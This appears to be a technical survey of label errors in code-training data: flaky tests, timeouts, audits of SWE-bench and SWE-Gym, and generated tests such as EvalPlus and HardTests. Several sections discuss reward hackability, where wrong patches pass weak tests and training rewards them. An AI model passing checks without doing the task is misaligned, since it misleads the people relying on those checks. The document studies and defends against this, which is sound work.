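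A time limit in seconds doesn't carry over reliably from one system to another. Chambon and colleagues tried to use running times recorded on the machines that were also training their model to predict running times on a dedicated service that isolates each program. Across 36,660 pairs of measurements, their predictions were less accurate than guessing the average, so multiplying a limit by a constant would be a poor way to convert it. The original tests in their collection took 0.088 seconds on average, so an extra delay of 0.1 seconds would more than double the running time, though it would hardly matter against a 10-second limit. A sensible limit is based on the reference solution's running time on the machines that will run the candidates, with a wide margin added.

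Running several known solutions to a problem can show whether a test is too demanding. Chambon and colleagues removed generated correctness tests on which more than 20% of the verified solutions timed out, removing at most a quarter of the generated tests for any problem.

### Whether a slow program belongs on the rejected side

Some programs time out on any machine. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reran contest programs that had exceeded their time limits, giving them 100 times as long. The programs came from 18 versions of a model's training, with 69–167 from each. Depending on the version, 42–68% of the programs still timed out, 16–40% passed every test, 5–14% ran out of memory and 1–11% gave a wrong answer.

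A timeout is therefore a poor guide to whether a program's logic is correct. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to judge the programs that the longer runs had not settled, and checked disputed cases by hand. Combining both steps, they reclassified 5–32% of the original timeouts as correctness failures.

In a programming contest, the time limit is part of the task. Large inputs rule out brute force, so a program that takes 100 times the limit hasn't solved the problem and is correctly labeled as rejected, even if its logic is sound.

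Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using either all the tests or only those with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, which slow programs can pass. On hard problems, the model trained on short inputs exceeded a time or memory limit in 17.3% of its attempts, compared with 8.7% for the model trained on all the tests. But it gave a wrong answer or crashed in only 37.5% of attempts, compared with 49.0%. The two models solved similar shares of the problems. Rejecting slow programs seems to push a model toward faster algorithms that it can't always implement correctly. Training on preference pairs may not produce the same tradeoff.

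Most MBPP tasks have no stated time limit, so a slow program that returns the right results is still correct. Pairing it with a faster correct program gives a tie on correctness, and such pairs don't belong in a dataset meant to teach correctness. A developer who wants faster code can put them in a separate dataset with its own label, provided the difference in speed is well above the timing noise.

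Rerunning a timed-out program with the same limit on a lightly loaded machine shows whether load caused the timeout. If the program still times out, a run with a longer limit may show whether it is slow, wrong or short of memory. If a 10-second limit is raised 100-fold, that run could take nearly 17 minutes per program, so it is practical only for programs about to enter a preference pair.

### When the sandbox itself fails

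Sometimes the tests never run because a container fails to start or the service stops responding. Wang and colleagues check their sandbox service every 30 seconds and restart it if something is wrong. They retry a failed request up to five times, 60 seconds apart, and give a reward of zero to any program that still has no result.

In their reinforcement-learning setup, giving zero reward when results are lost is meant to be harmless, because a group with identical rewards teaches the model nothing. This argument fails if only some programs in the group lose their results, because their zeros then look like ordinary failures. It also fails for stored preference data, where a zero would permanently label an untested program as rejected.

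Ding and colleagues used a safer rule. They counted a run as finished only if the test command completed without a launch error, a timeout or an out-of-memory shutdown, and produced output their software could read. On four tasks from one JavaScript project, the tests exceeded the 8-gibibyte memory limit, so the researchers recorded those control runs as incomplete instead of treating the patches as wrong.

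### A procedure for stable labels

A developer can combine these measures in the following order.

1. Fix the environment. Pin every package version, the time zone and the test order, and start each program in a fresh process. Li, Wang and colleagues send package downloads through a frozen mirror, so that an installation returns identical files each time. For the few tasks whose tests contact a website, they record the responses while the reference solution runs and replay them later, and they exclude a task if a new request doesn't match the recording. Any mirror should also hold the packages that other valid solutions might need.

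2. Fix the random seeds, but use a different one for each rerun. With a single hash seed, `list(set(words))` passes a given test every time or fails it every time, and an occasional false positive can become a permanent one. Three recorded seeds keep the runs repeatable and still give the bug a chance to show.

3. Run the reference solution three times on the labeling machines at normal load. Drop the task, or repair its tests, if the results differ. Use the slowest of the three times to set the limit.

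4. Record the outcome of each candidate as a pass, a test failure, a timeout, a memory failure or no verdict. Retry those with no verdict after a pause, and never convert them to failures.

5. Choose a provisional pair, then run both programs twice more. If a task has 16 samples and yields one pair, this adds four runs to the original 16. Leave some time between runs, because a machine that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded a second later. In the earlier example of easy tasks on an unstable machine, 48% of the failing programs were right. If the failures are independent, requiring three in a row reduces that share to under 4%.

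6. Examine any timeout separately, with a run on a quiet machine and then a longer limit. Keep the program on the rejected side if the task sets a time limit that it clearly breaks, or if the longer run gives a wrong answer.

7. If either program's verdict still varies or remains unknown, replace that program with another from the same task whose verdict is stable. If there isn't one, drop the pair.

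## Auditing what a test suite accepts and rejects

Rerunning the tests does not reveal labels that are consistently wrong. `delete_all` passes the three tests for Task 11 on every run, even though it deletes too much. To find errors like this, a developer has to check the labels on a sample of programs against something other than the tests that produced them.

### Checking programs that pass

An audit of passing programs has five steps.

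1. Sample programs from the model that will supply the pairs, using the same prompts and settings. Figures from another model are a poor substitute.
2. Collect the programs that pass. Check identical copies only once, but keep count of them, because the pipeline may draw any copy as a chosen program.
3. Look for an input on which each program behaves differently from a reference solution.
4. Decide whether the task forbids the difference.
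5. Report the wrong share for each task, with the number of programs behind it and the number that remain undecided.

In Task 11, `delete_all` and a correct solution return different results when asked to remove "a" from "banana", and the task clearly forbids the result from `delete_all`. Other differences don't matter. If the argument is "na" instead of a single letter, `delete_ends` returns "baa", while a reference that compares one letter at a time returns "banana" unchanged. The task asks for the removal of a character, so "na" is not a valid input and the difference is not evidence against either program.

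Steps 3 and 4 are much harder for repository tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) rechecked 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. Running all the projects' test files exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%), so this is a sensible first check.

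The researchers then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix. They ran each new test 20 times on both versions and kept it only if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once. By this rule, 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the fix, and 215 of them had passed all the developers' tests.

One of the issues was about SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Under a certain setting, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error saying that they were imaginary. A patch removed the error by skipping the check under that setting. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which the developers' fix still rejects.

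When the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right and could not settle the other 51. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting such cases separately instead of counting them as right or wrong. They also warn against mixing percentages that have different denominators. The 22 wrong patches are 29% of a sample drawn from patches that already looked suspicious. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, assuming that the sample was typical and counting none of the unsettled cases as wrong.

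The per-task figures in step 5 matter because a pipeline that takes one pair per task gives every task equal weight, no matter how few of its programs passed.

### What a small sample can show

Many tasks have only a handful of passing programs, and a clean result on a handful means little. If the true wrong share is $p$, the probability of finding no wrong program among four is $(1-p)^4$. With $p=0.5$ that is 6%, so four clean programs don't rule out a wrong share of one half at the usual 5% level. The highest share they leave open is

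$$
1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 53\%.
$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method, allows for error in both directions and gives a higher limit of $1-0.025^{1/4}\approx 60\%$, using the formula in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022).

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the audit finds no errors, because the standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues against intervals of this type for small evaluations and recommends exact or Bayesian ones.

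These limits also assume that the audit recognizes every wrong program it examines. If it catches only half of them, the limits double.

| Passing programs checked, none found wrong | Highest wrong share still plausible | The same, if the audit catches half of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 100% |
| 16 | 17% | 34% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

One confirmed counterexample proves that a task's test suite has a gap, but finding none rarely shows that the suite is sound. To estimate how often passing programs are wrong across the whole dataset, a developer can check one passing program from each of many tasks. If 15 out of 100 are wrong, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 9% to 24%.

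### Checking programs that fail

When a program fails a test, that test already provides an input on which the program and the reference solution behave differently. The auditor then has to decide whether the task forbids the difference. To do this, the auditor finds the assertion that failed (a single check inside the test, such as a comparison with an expected value) and asks whether someone with only the task and the existing code could have known what the assertion requires.

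Tests can reject correct solutions by requiring things the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, that asks for diagrams to show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a solution that gives the function another name fails before any test has run. In another task, the developers had fixed three problems in a SymPy function at once, and the tests check all three fixes even though the description covers only one of the problems.

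A test that requires exact wording can also reject correct code. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes an issue in the astronomy library Astropy that calls for an error message naming the missing columns, but the test accepts only the sentence the developers wrote.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, choosing only tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description didn't mention. Wu and colleagues point out that, because of how the tasks were chosen, the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty,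 despite engineers having already screened it once.

A task that no model solves may well have a bad test. Wang, Xu and He labeled all 500 tasks by hand, looking for mismatches between the issue and the developers' change. They found mismatches in 13.6% of all tasks, in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 coding agents had solved, and in 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. A review by agents under a researcher's supervision flagged 200 tasks, and software engineers flagged 249. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, which suggests that false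 positives are easier to overlook.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of the repairs, 223 changed only the files that run and grade the tests, so the 480 tasks do not give a rate of wrong verdicts. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the project's own audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Whenever they added a missing requirement to a description, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for false negatives in general, because it produces a correct program written without seeing the reference solution.

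### SWE-Gym-Verified

Benchmarks are small enough for engineers to read. For training data, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had language models do most of the reading and checked the models' findings by running code. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, one of the two collections that Li, Wang and colleagues had screened for flaky tests. SWE-Gym accepts a task if the original code fails the tests and the developers' fix passes them. This shows that one correct patch passes, but not that every correct patch would.

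Two models from different families, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. They judged whether the assertion could reject a patch that meets the issue's requirements. Their input included the tests, the developers' fix and the surrounding code, but not how often any model had solved the task.

When either model family flagged an assertion, coding agents from both wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the developers' fix in the flagged detail. The agents ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a witness and the family that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. In 374 tasks, mostly ones where the families disagreed or were unsure, each family reviewed the other's witness and the two debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks. Running the tests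 proves that they reject the witness, but models still judge whether it is a correct solution.

Of the 2,001 tasks with judged assertions, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Both families upheld the verdict for 963 of them. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour the issue didn't ask for. Unstated interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

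Some cases depend on how one reads the issue. In a task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the issue reports that a function mishandles arrays with zero dimensions, and the test also checks a plain integer. One family held that checking the integer went beyond the issue. The other pointed out that the issue states the underlying cause and demonstrates it with an integer.

The researchers repaired 184 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, and removed most of the others. One repaired task concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue specifies the type of error to raise when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also requires an exact message. Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, failed all eight attempts at the original task. After they added a sentence giving the message, it succeeded in seven of eight. Across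 the repaired tasks they measured with and without the added requirement, passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while unchanged tasks they remeasured stayed level. This is probably the best evidence that the verdicts are mostly sound, because adding the requirement would hardly help if the model had been failing for other reasons.

Two authors also judged a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions checked something that neither the issue nor the code settles. Of 30 unflagged assertions, one author thought the same of only 3 and the other of only 1. If a quarter of the 1,091 verdicts were mistaken, about 40% of the tasks would still have a test that rejects correct fixes.

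To measure false positives, the two families labeled 1,854 distinct passing patches without seeing the tests or the developers' fix. A patch counted as wrong only if both families labeled it incorrect and a script confirmed this by giving the same output on the original code and the developers' fix but a different output on the patch. Of the patches, 26.1% were wrong. One of these, for the data-analysis library pandas, passed every test but ignored one of the function's arguments.

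The 26% is the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the false-positive rate, and it could be too low or too high. The rule catches only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. Another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined, including 172 that both families called incorrect without a script to prove it. If all the undetermined patches were wrong, the share would be 63%. The two human annotators agreed with only 10 and 12 of the 15 false positives they examined, which would lower the 26% to around 17–21%.

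The models' part of the audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Using only one model's initial ratings would be cheaper and might find tests that reject correct fixes nearly as well, since Claude's initial ratings matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. The researchers did not test whether training on data cleaned this way gives the same benefit.

### Training on the audited tasks

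Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO three times on each of four sets of 512 tasks. The first set contained original tasks. The second contained audited tasks of matching difficulty, 314 of which were also in the first set. The third contained the same tasks as the second, with added tests against false positives. The fourth imitated a common filter. It was the first set, but with the 77 tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts replaced by tasks it sometimes solved. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on two benchmarks from other projects, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

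| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 (638 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |
| Original tasks, filtered by pass rate | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |

Runs on the audited tasks gained 2.4 points more than runs on the original tasks on one benchmark and 2.7 points more on the other. With three runs per set, this is moderate evidence. The two sets' results overlap on each benchmark, but every audited run had a larger average gain across both than every original run. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones.

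The filter did not substitute for the audit. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the filtered set scored 3.1 points lower than the audited one, and the gap remained at least 1.6 points when any single run was excluded. Whether the filter helped at all is less certain. The filtered set scored lower than the unfiltered originals, but it would have scored slightly higher without one bad run.

Training with the added tests made no detectable difference to the model. The tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. On those 143 tasks, the model trained with the added tests earned about 13 points less reward than the model trained without them. But when the researchers regraded the second model's patches with the added tests, its reward fell by almost as much, so stricter grading explains most of the gap.

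This result leaves open whether false positives do harm, because three-quarters of them remained and both benchmarks use their original tests, which also accept wrong patches. A model that had stopped writing such patches might therefore score no higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also mention Arctic-SWE, another 2026 project, which reports a gain from strengthening the tests of 4,889 tasks, though the gain comes from single runs. Rajan cites a training comparison on MBPP that found a difference of only 0.20 points.

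### Why filtering by pass rate misses the harmful errors

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but this can leave most of the faulty tasks in place. In the original set, 57 of the 77 never-solved tasks (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks (20%). Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove only 40% of the tasks with such tests.

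Those tasks had almost no influence on training, however, because GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. The three runs on the original tasks produced 2,365 such groups, and only 21 came from never-solved faulty tasks. Sometimes-solved faulty tasks supplied 461, about a fifth, and the filter keeps all of those tasks. A pass rate shows whether attempts receive different verdicts, but not whether the difference is related to correctness.

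In one pandas task, the patch must add a warning when a user passes literal JSON text to a function. The issue doesn't specify how to word the warning, but the test accepts only the developers' exact wording. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two used the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they phrased it differently. The training update therefore favoured the developers' sentence over others that served equally well.

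The researchers checked how often this happens by masking the flagged assertions and rerunning the tests on patches that had failed. They could do this fully for 20 of the faulty tasks that were sometimes solved, and 30% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Anyone with stored programs can repeat the check without generating new samples.

### Wrong patches in data already used for training

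In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) audited two public datasets that other teams had used to fine-tune coding models. The SWE-smith data contains 5,016 records of agents at work, which its creators kept because the final patch in each had passed the tests. Rajan took one patch per task from 12 repositories, leaving out patches identical to the reference fix, and obtained usable comparisons for 873 patches.

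For each patch, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked the inputs that the issue described. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, discarded any input that gave two different results, and then ran the script on the patch. If the patch and the reference fix gave different results on an input the issue described, a model reviewed the patch and classified the difference as an error or not.

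| | SWE-smith (873 patches) | R2E-Gym (485 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the reference on an input the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Judged wrong | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format in the output. Counting differences on any input, including inputs that weren't described, would have flagged 60.7% of the SWE-smith patches. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did, so comparing a patch with a reference solution doesn't always show whether the patch is correct either.

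A second model, which did not see the earlier verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 SWE-smith patches judged wrong and judged 32 others wrong. Both models judged 6.4% of the patches wrong, and at least one model judged 10.5% wrong. No person labeled any of these patches, and the 12 repositories were not a random sample.

The 6.9% is well below the 26.1% from SWE-Gym, but the two audits covered different errors in different data. Rajan reviewed only differences on inputs that the issue describes, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted only damage to behaviour that the fix should not have changed. A patch that solves the reported problem but breaks a neighbouring function could count as wrong in the SWE-Gym audit and never reach Rajan's reviewers, so a thorough audit should check for both kinds of error.

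Rajan also examined tests that a model had written to repair weak suites on SWE-bench Verified. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, for reasons such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the documented behaviour. Adding such tests to a suite would make it reject correct programs. When another model judged that a test would catch a particular wrong patch, it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that execution could settle, so its approval was not a reliable safeguard. Developers should run every new test on the reference solution, which must pass, and on the wrong program it targets, which must fail.

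Repairing tests that reject correct programs doesn't fix tests that accept wrong ones. Dan and colleagues' engineers added one assertion but wrote no other new tests. Rajan searched for weak spots in a sample of 100 tasks from their repaired benchmark and found 23 that accepted a wrong patch. This result measures what the tests permit, and an ordinary model's share of wrong patches could be far lower.

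### What carries over to preference pairs

All these audits concern repository tasks, and the models were trained with fine-tuning or GRPO, not DPO. The gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points therefore do not predict the gains from auditing preference data. Part of the gain may depend on GRPO, because tasks that were unsolved at first were more often solvable in the audited set and began to produce passing patches as the model improved. An offline pipeline gets no pairs from such tasks.

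Fine-tuning on passing programs trains the model to imitate false positives, while a false negative only removes a correct program from the training data. DPO also learns from the rejected program, so both errors affect it, as they do GRPO. Rajan's figures therefore apply only to the chosen program in a pair.

The result about filtering applies most directly to preference data. A preference pipeline automatically drops tasks that are never solved and keeps those that are sometimes solved, where faulty tests produce wrong labels. With one pair per task, about a fifth of the pairs from the original SWE-Gym set would come from tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. If 30% of the failed patches on those tasks are correct, as the masking check suggests, then about 6% of the rejected patches across all pairs would be correct.

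Combining this rate with a 26% share of wrong patches among the chosen ones suggests that about 70% of the pairs in a repository preference dataset would be sound, 24% would contain two wrong patches, 4% would contain two right ones, and between 1% and 2% would be inverted. If the undetermined patches were also all wrong, only about a third of the pairs would be sound. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the two rates come from different sets of tasks.

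Over-specific tests should be less of a problem for short function tasks, because the prompt normally gives the function's name and describes its inputs and output. Tests for these tasks can still reject correct solutions by requiring an exact string or an arbitrary ordering.

When an audit finds an unstated requirement, preference data can be repaired without changing the programs. Adding the requirement to the prompt makes the old verdict correct, because the rejected program now fails to do what the prompt asks. However, the stored programs were answers to the old prompt, and a model given the requirement will usually meet it. Sampling again from the new prompt produces rejected programs with mistakes that the model still makes.

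## Adding tests to catch wrong programs

When an audit shows that a test suite accepts wrong programs, the fix is to add inputs on which those programs fail. One more test would be enough for Task 11, because `delete_all` fails on any string that contains the character three times. Writing such tests by hand for thousands of tasks would take too long, so researchers generate them.

### How EvalPlus makes tests

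*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus to strengthen HumanEval, which has 9.6 tests per task on average. One HumanEval task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. ChatGPT wrote a function that passed all of HumanEval's tests for the task, even though it sorted the shared elements and then turned them into a set, which loses the order.

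EvalPlus adds tests in four steps.

1. ChatGPT gets the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to write harder ones. This gives about 30 seed inputs per task.
2. A mutation program changes the seeds according to their type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, removes or repeats an item in a list, and removes or repeats part of a string. Each valid result joins the pool and can change again, until there are about 1,000 more inputs.
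3. EvalPlus discards inputs that break the task's contract, a set of assertions such as `n > 0` that define which inputs the task allows. The researchers wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks.
4. EvalPlus runs the reference solution on the remaining inputs and stores its outputs. A candidate program passes if its outputs match.

In Task 11, repeating one "l" in "hello" gives "helllo". The correct answer is "helo", but `delete_all` returns "heo" and fails. Mutation could also turn the character argument "l" into "ll", which the task doesn't allow. A contract that requires a single character would remove that input.

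The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. MBPP+ applies the same method to MBPP, with about 105 added tests for each of its 378 tasks.

Most of these tests are redundant. Liu, Xia and colleagues built a version of HumanEval+ with only 16 tests per task, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full suite. They chose tests that together ran the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, caught the same artificial bugs and caught the same wrong programs from other models. The last criterion mattered most. Tests chosen only to cover the branches left GPT-4 at 86.0%, while tests chosen only to catch the wrong programs lowered its score to 78.7%. A developer building preference data has already sampled plenty of wrong programs that can be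 used to choose tests. A smaller suite also gives correct programs fewer chances to fail by accident.

### Generators for contest problems

Mutation works less well when inputs must have a particular structure. A topological-sort problem, for example, asks for an order of tasks in which every task comes after the ones it depends on. The input must be a graph without cycles, and changing a single edge can create one. CodeContests used mutation to extend its test suites. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million of the generated tests and found that only 67.1% satisfied the constraints in the problem statements.

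Wang, Liu and colleagues used language-model agents to replace these tests. One agent reads the problem and writes a generator, a program that produces inputs of a chosen size and shape, and about 20 commands for running it. The generator can build inputs too large for a language model to write out, such as a graph with a million nodes. Another agent writes a validator, a program that checks each input against the problem's constraints. If an input breaks a constraint, the first agent gets the error message and corrects the generator. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a similar system, which also uses a validator to keep correct programs from failing on malformed inputs.

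Many contest problems have several valid answers, so another agent writes a checker, a program that tests whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with one stored answer. For topological sort, the checker accepts any order that satisfies the dependencies.

The researchers compared the original and new tests on 1.72 million contest submissions whose correctness they already knew. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the right programs and at least 90% of the wrong ones. Because these tests fail nearly every program, they rarely yield a preference pair, and when they do, the rejected program is about as likely to be right as any program the model writes. The new suites nearly doubled the number of problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of right programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The smallest version had a quarter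 as many tests as the original dataset but still had over 80% more such problems, so valid inputs and proper checkers evidently mattered more than the number of tests.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides test suites for 26,600 contest problems, with special attention to wrong programs that look plausible. GPT-4o first describes flawed solutions to a problem, such as brute force, and then writes generators for inputs that should make them fail. One example problem asks for the total length of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately would pass on random trees, which are shallow, but it is very slow on a tree that forms one long chain, so a generator that builds chains would catch it.

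To get the expected outputs, HardTestGen runs up to eight human-written solutions and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. It costs about $0.23 per problem. The table compares the resulting tests, HardTests, with those of two older datasets, using programs from two models on 1,253 problems. It weights the four difficulty levels equally.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: wrong share of passing programs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: right programs rejected | GPT-4o: wrong share of passing programs | GPT-4o: right programs rejected |
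|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 39.0% | 21.0% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| CodeContests | 48.4% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.5% |

HardTests reduced both kinds of error. Its advantage came largely from program-generated inputs. With only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 57.6% of the Qwen model's passing programs were wrong. Even with HardTests, 44% of the Qwen model's passing programs were wrong in the hardest group of problems, down from 82% with TACO's tests.

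On programs written by people, HardTests accepted more correct programs than TACO, but a slightly larger share of the programs it passed were wrong (20.9% against 18.5%). He, Choi and colleagues point out that wrong programs from models are more often too slow than wrong programs from people (30.0% against 14.9%), and large inputs are good at catching slow programs. The benefit of an augmented suite, like a false-positive rate, depends on who writes the programs.

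### Tests aimed at one program

Another way to add tests is to attack individual programs. In some programming contests, participants can "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model that reads a program, runs it on small inputs to check suspected bugs, and then writes a generator for a larger input that should make the program fail. The attack succeeds only if the input is valid, the reference solution passes and the target program fails.

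Before attacking a program, CodeHacker tests whether its own validator and checker accept invalid inputs or wrong outputs, or reject valid inputs or correct outputs, and repairs any faults it finds. People had to help with fewer than 5% of cases. Experts inspected 600 of the finished attacks and found every input valid. Shi and colleagues report that the new tests caught more wrong programs in existing datasets and improved models trained on them with reinforcement learning.

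This approach suits preference data because a developer needs to attack only the programs that will be used as chosen responses. With one pair per task, that means attacking one program instead of sixteen. But CodeHacker's targets were programs that official contest tests had already rejected. A failed attack on a program of unknown correctness is only weak evidence that the program is correct.

### How added tests go wrong

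Added tests can reject right programs, and Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found several examples in MBPP+.

Some added tests are wrong because the reference solution is faulty. MBPP task 806 asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its best result so far instead of keeping the maximum, so 48 of the 102 added tests expect a wrong answer. For "Aaa" they expect 0, although the longest run is 1. The reference still passes every added test, because it produced the expected outputs, but comparing it with a second, independently written solution can reveal the fault. Liu, Xia and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's original solutions by comparing them with their own. One rejected 31 December 1999 as a date because its code was missing a pair of brackets.

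Other tests use inputs that the task doesn't allow. Task 267 requires an integer, but three added tests supply floating-point numbers such as 1000000.0. The reference happens to handle these, but a solution written for integers crashes. A validator or a contract should remove such inputs if its author noticed the constraint. Wang, Liu and colleagues could automatically detect a validator that rejected the problem statement's sample inputs, but not one that missed a rule.

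The reference may also do something the task doesn't require. Task 639 is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference also removes names with a capital after the first letter, such as "McKay", so a program that follows the instructions fails 38 of 111 added tests. Task 771 is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one added test uses an empty string. The task doesn't define the answer for that case, so a program passes only if it returns what the reference returns.

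Comparing outputs exactly also causes correct programs to be rejected when a problem has several valid answers. He, Choi and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems needed a special judging function, or checker. Wang, Liu and colleagues identified missing checkers and invalid test inputs as the two main reasons why CodeContests rejected so many correct programs.

Large inputs can also make a slow but correct program exceed its time limit, as happened in MBPP task 781. If the task itself sets no limit, a developer should allow more time or leave out the largest inputs.

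EvalPlus and the contest generators get expected outputs by running code. When a model instead writes the whole test, including the expected output, even the reference solution often fails it, as Rajan found with the repair tests for SWE-bench Verified.

### When stricter tests make pairs worse

An augmented suite can cut the false-positive rate and still reduce the number of sound pairs. Suppose the original tests accept 15% of wrong programs and reject 5% of right ones, as in the earlier examples, while the augmented suite accepts only 3% of wrong programs but rejects 10% of right ones because of a few faulty tests. The table gives the share of sound pairs, using the earlier formulas for $w$ and $r$.

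| Tests used | Hard tasks (30% of programs right) | Easy tasks (80% of programs right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite for both programs | 71.3% | 77.9% |
| Augmented suite for both programs | 88.9% | 70.2% |
| Augmented suite for the chosen program, original suite for the rejected one | 90.5% | 80.3% |

The extra tests remove many wrong programs from the chosen side on the hard tasks. The chosen side has few wrong programs on the easy tasks, and there the faulty tests move correct programs to the rejected side.

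As the last row shows, a developer can avoid this problem by requiring the chosen program to pass the augmented suite and taking the rejected program only from those that fail the original tests. A faulty added test then loses some data but doesn't cause any correct program to be rejected. However, programs like `delete_all`, which pass the original tests and fail the added ones, are also excluded. These are useful rejected programs because their mistakes are subtle, so it may be worth checking the test that each one failed and restoring the program if that test is sound.

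### A preregistered comparison on MBPP

More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better model. Zhang tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In one condition, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the roughly 105 added tests from MBPP+ instead. Both conditions used the same tasks, random seeds, settings and amount of computing, and each had five runs of 400 training steps. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, using only the added tests.

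Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the added ones. If the added tests were perfect, this would be the share of originally passing programs that were wrong.

This inexpensive audit predicted well which tasks would produce errors during training. Zhang ranked the tasks by the share of passing programs that failed the added tests, once before training and once during it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical order, and it barely changed after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the rewarded false positives, which is probably the study's most useful result for a developer with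 a limited budget.

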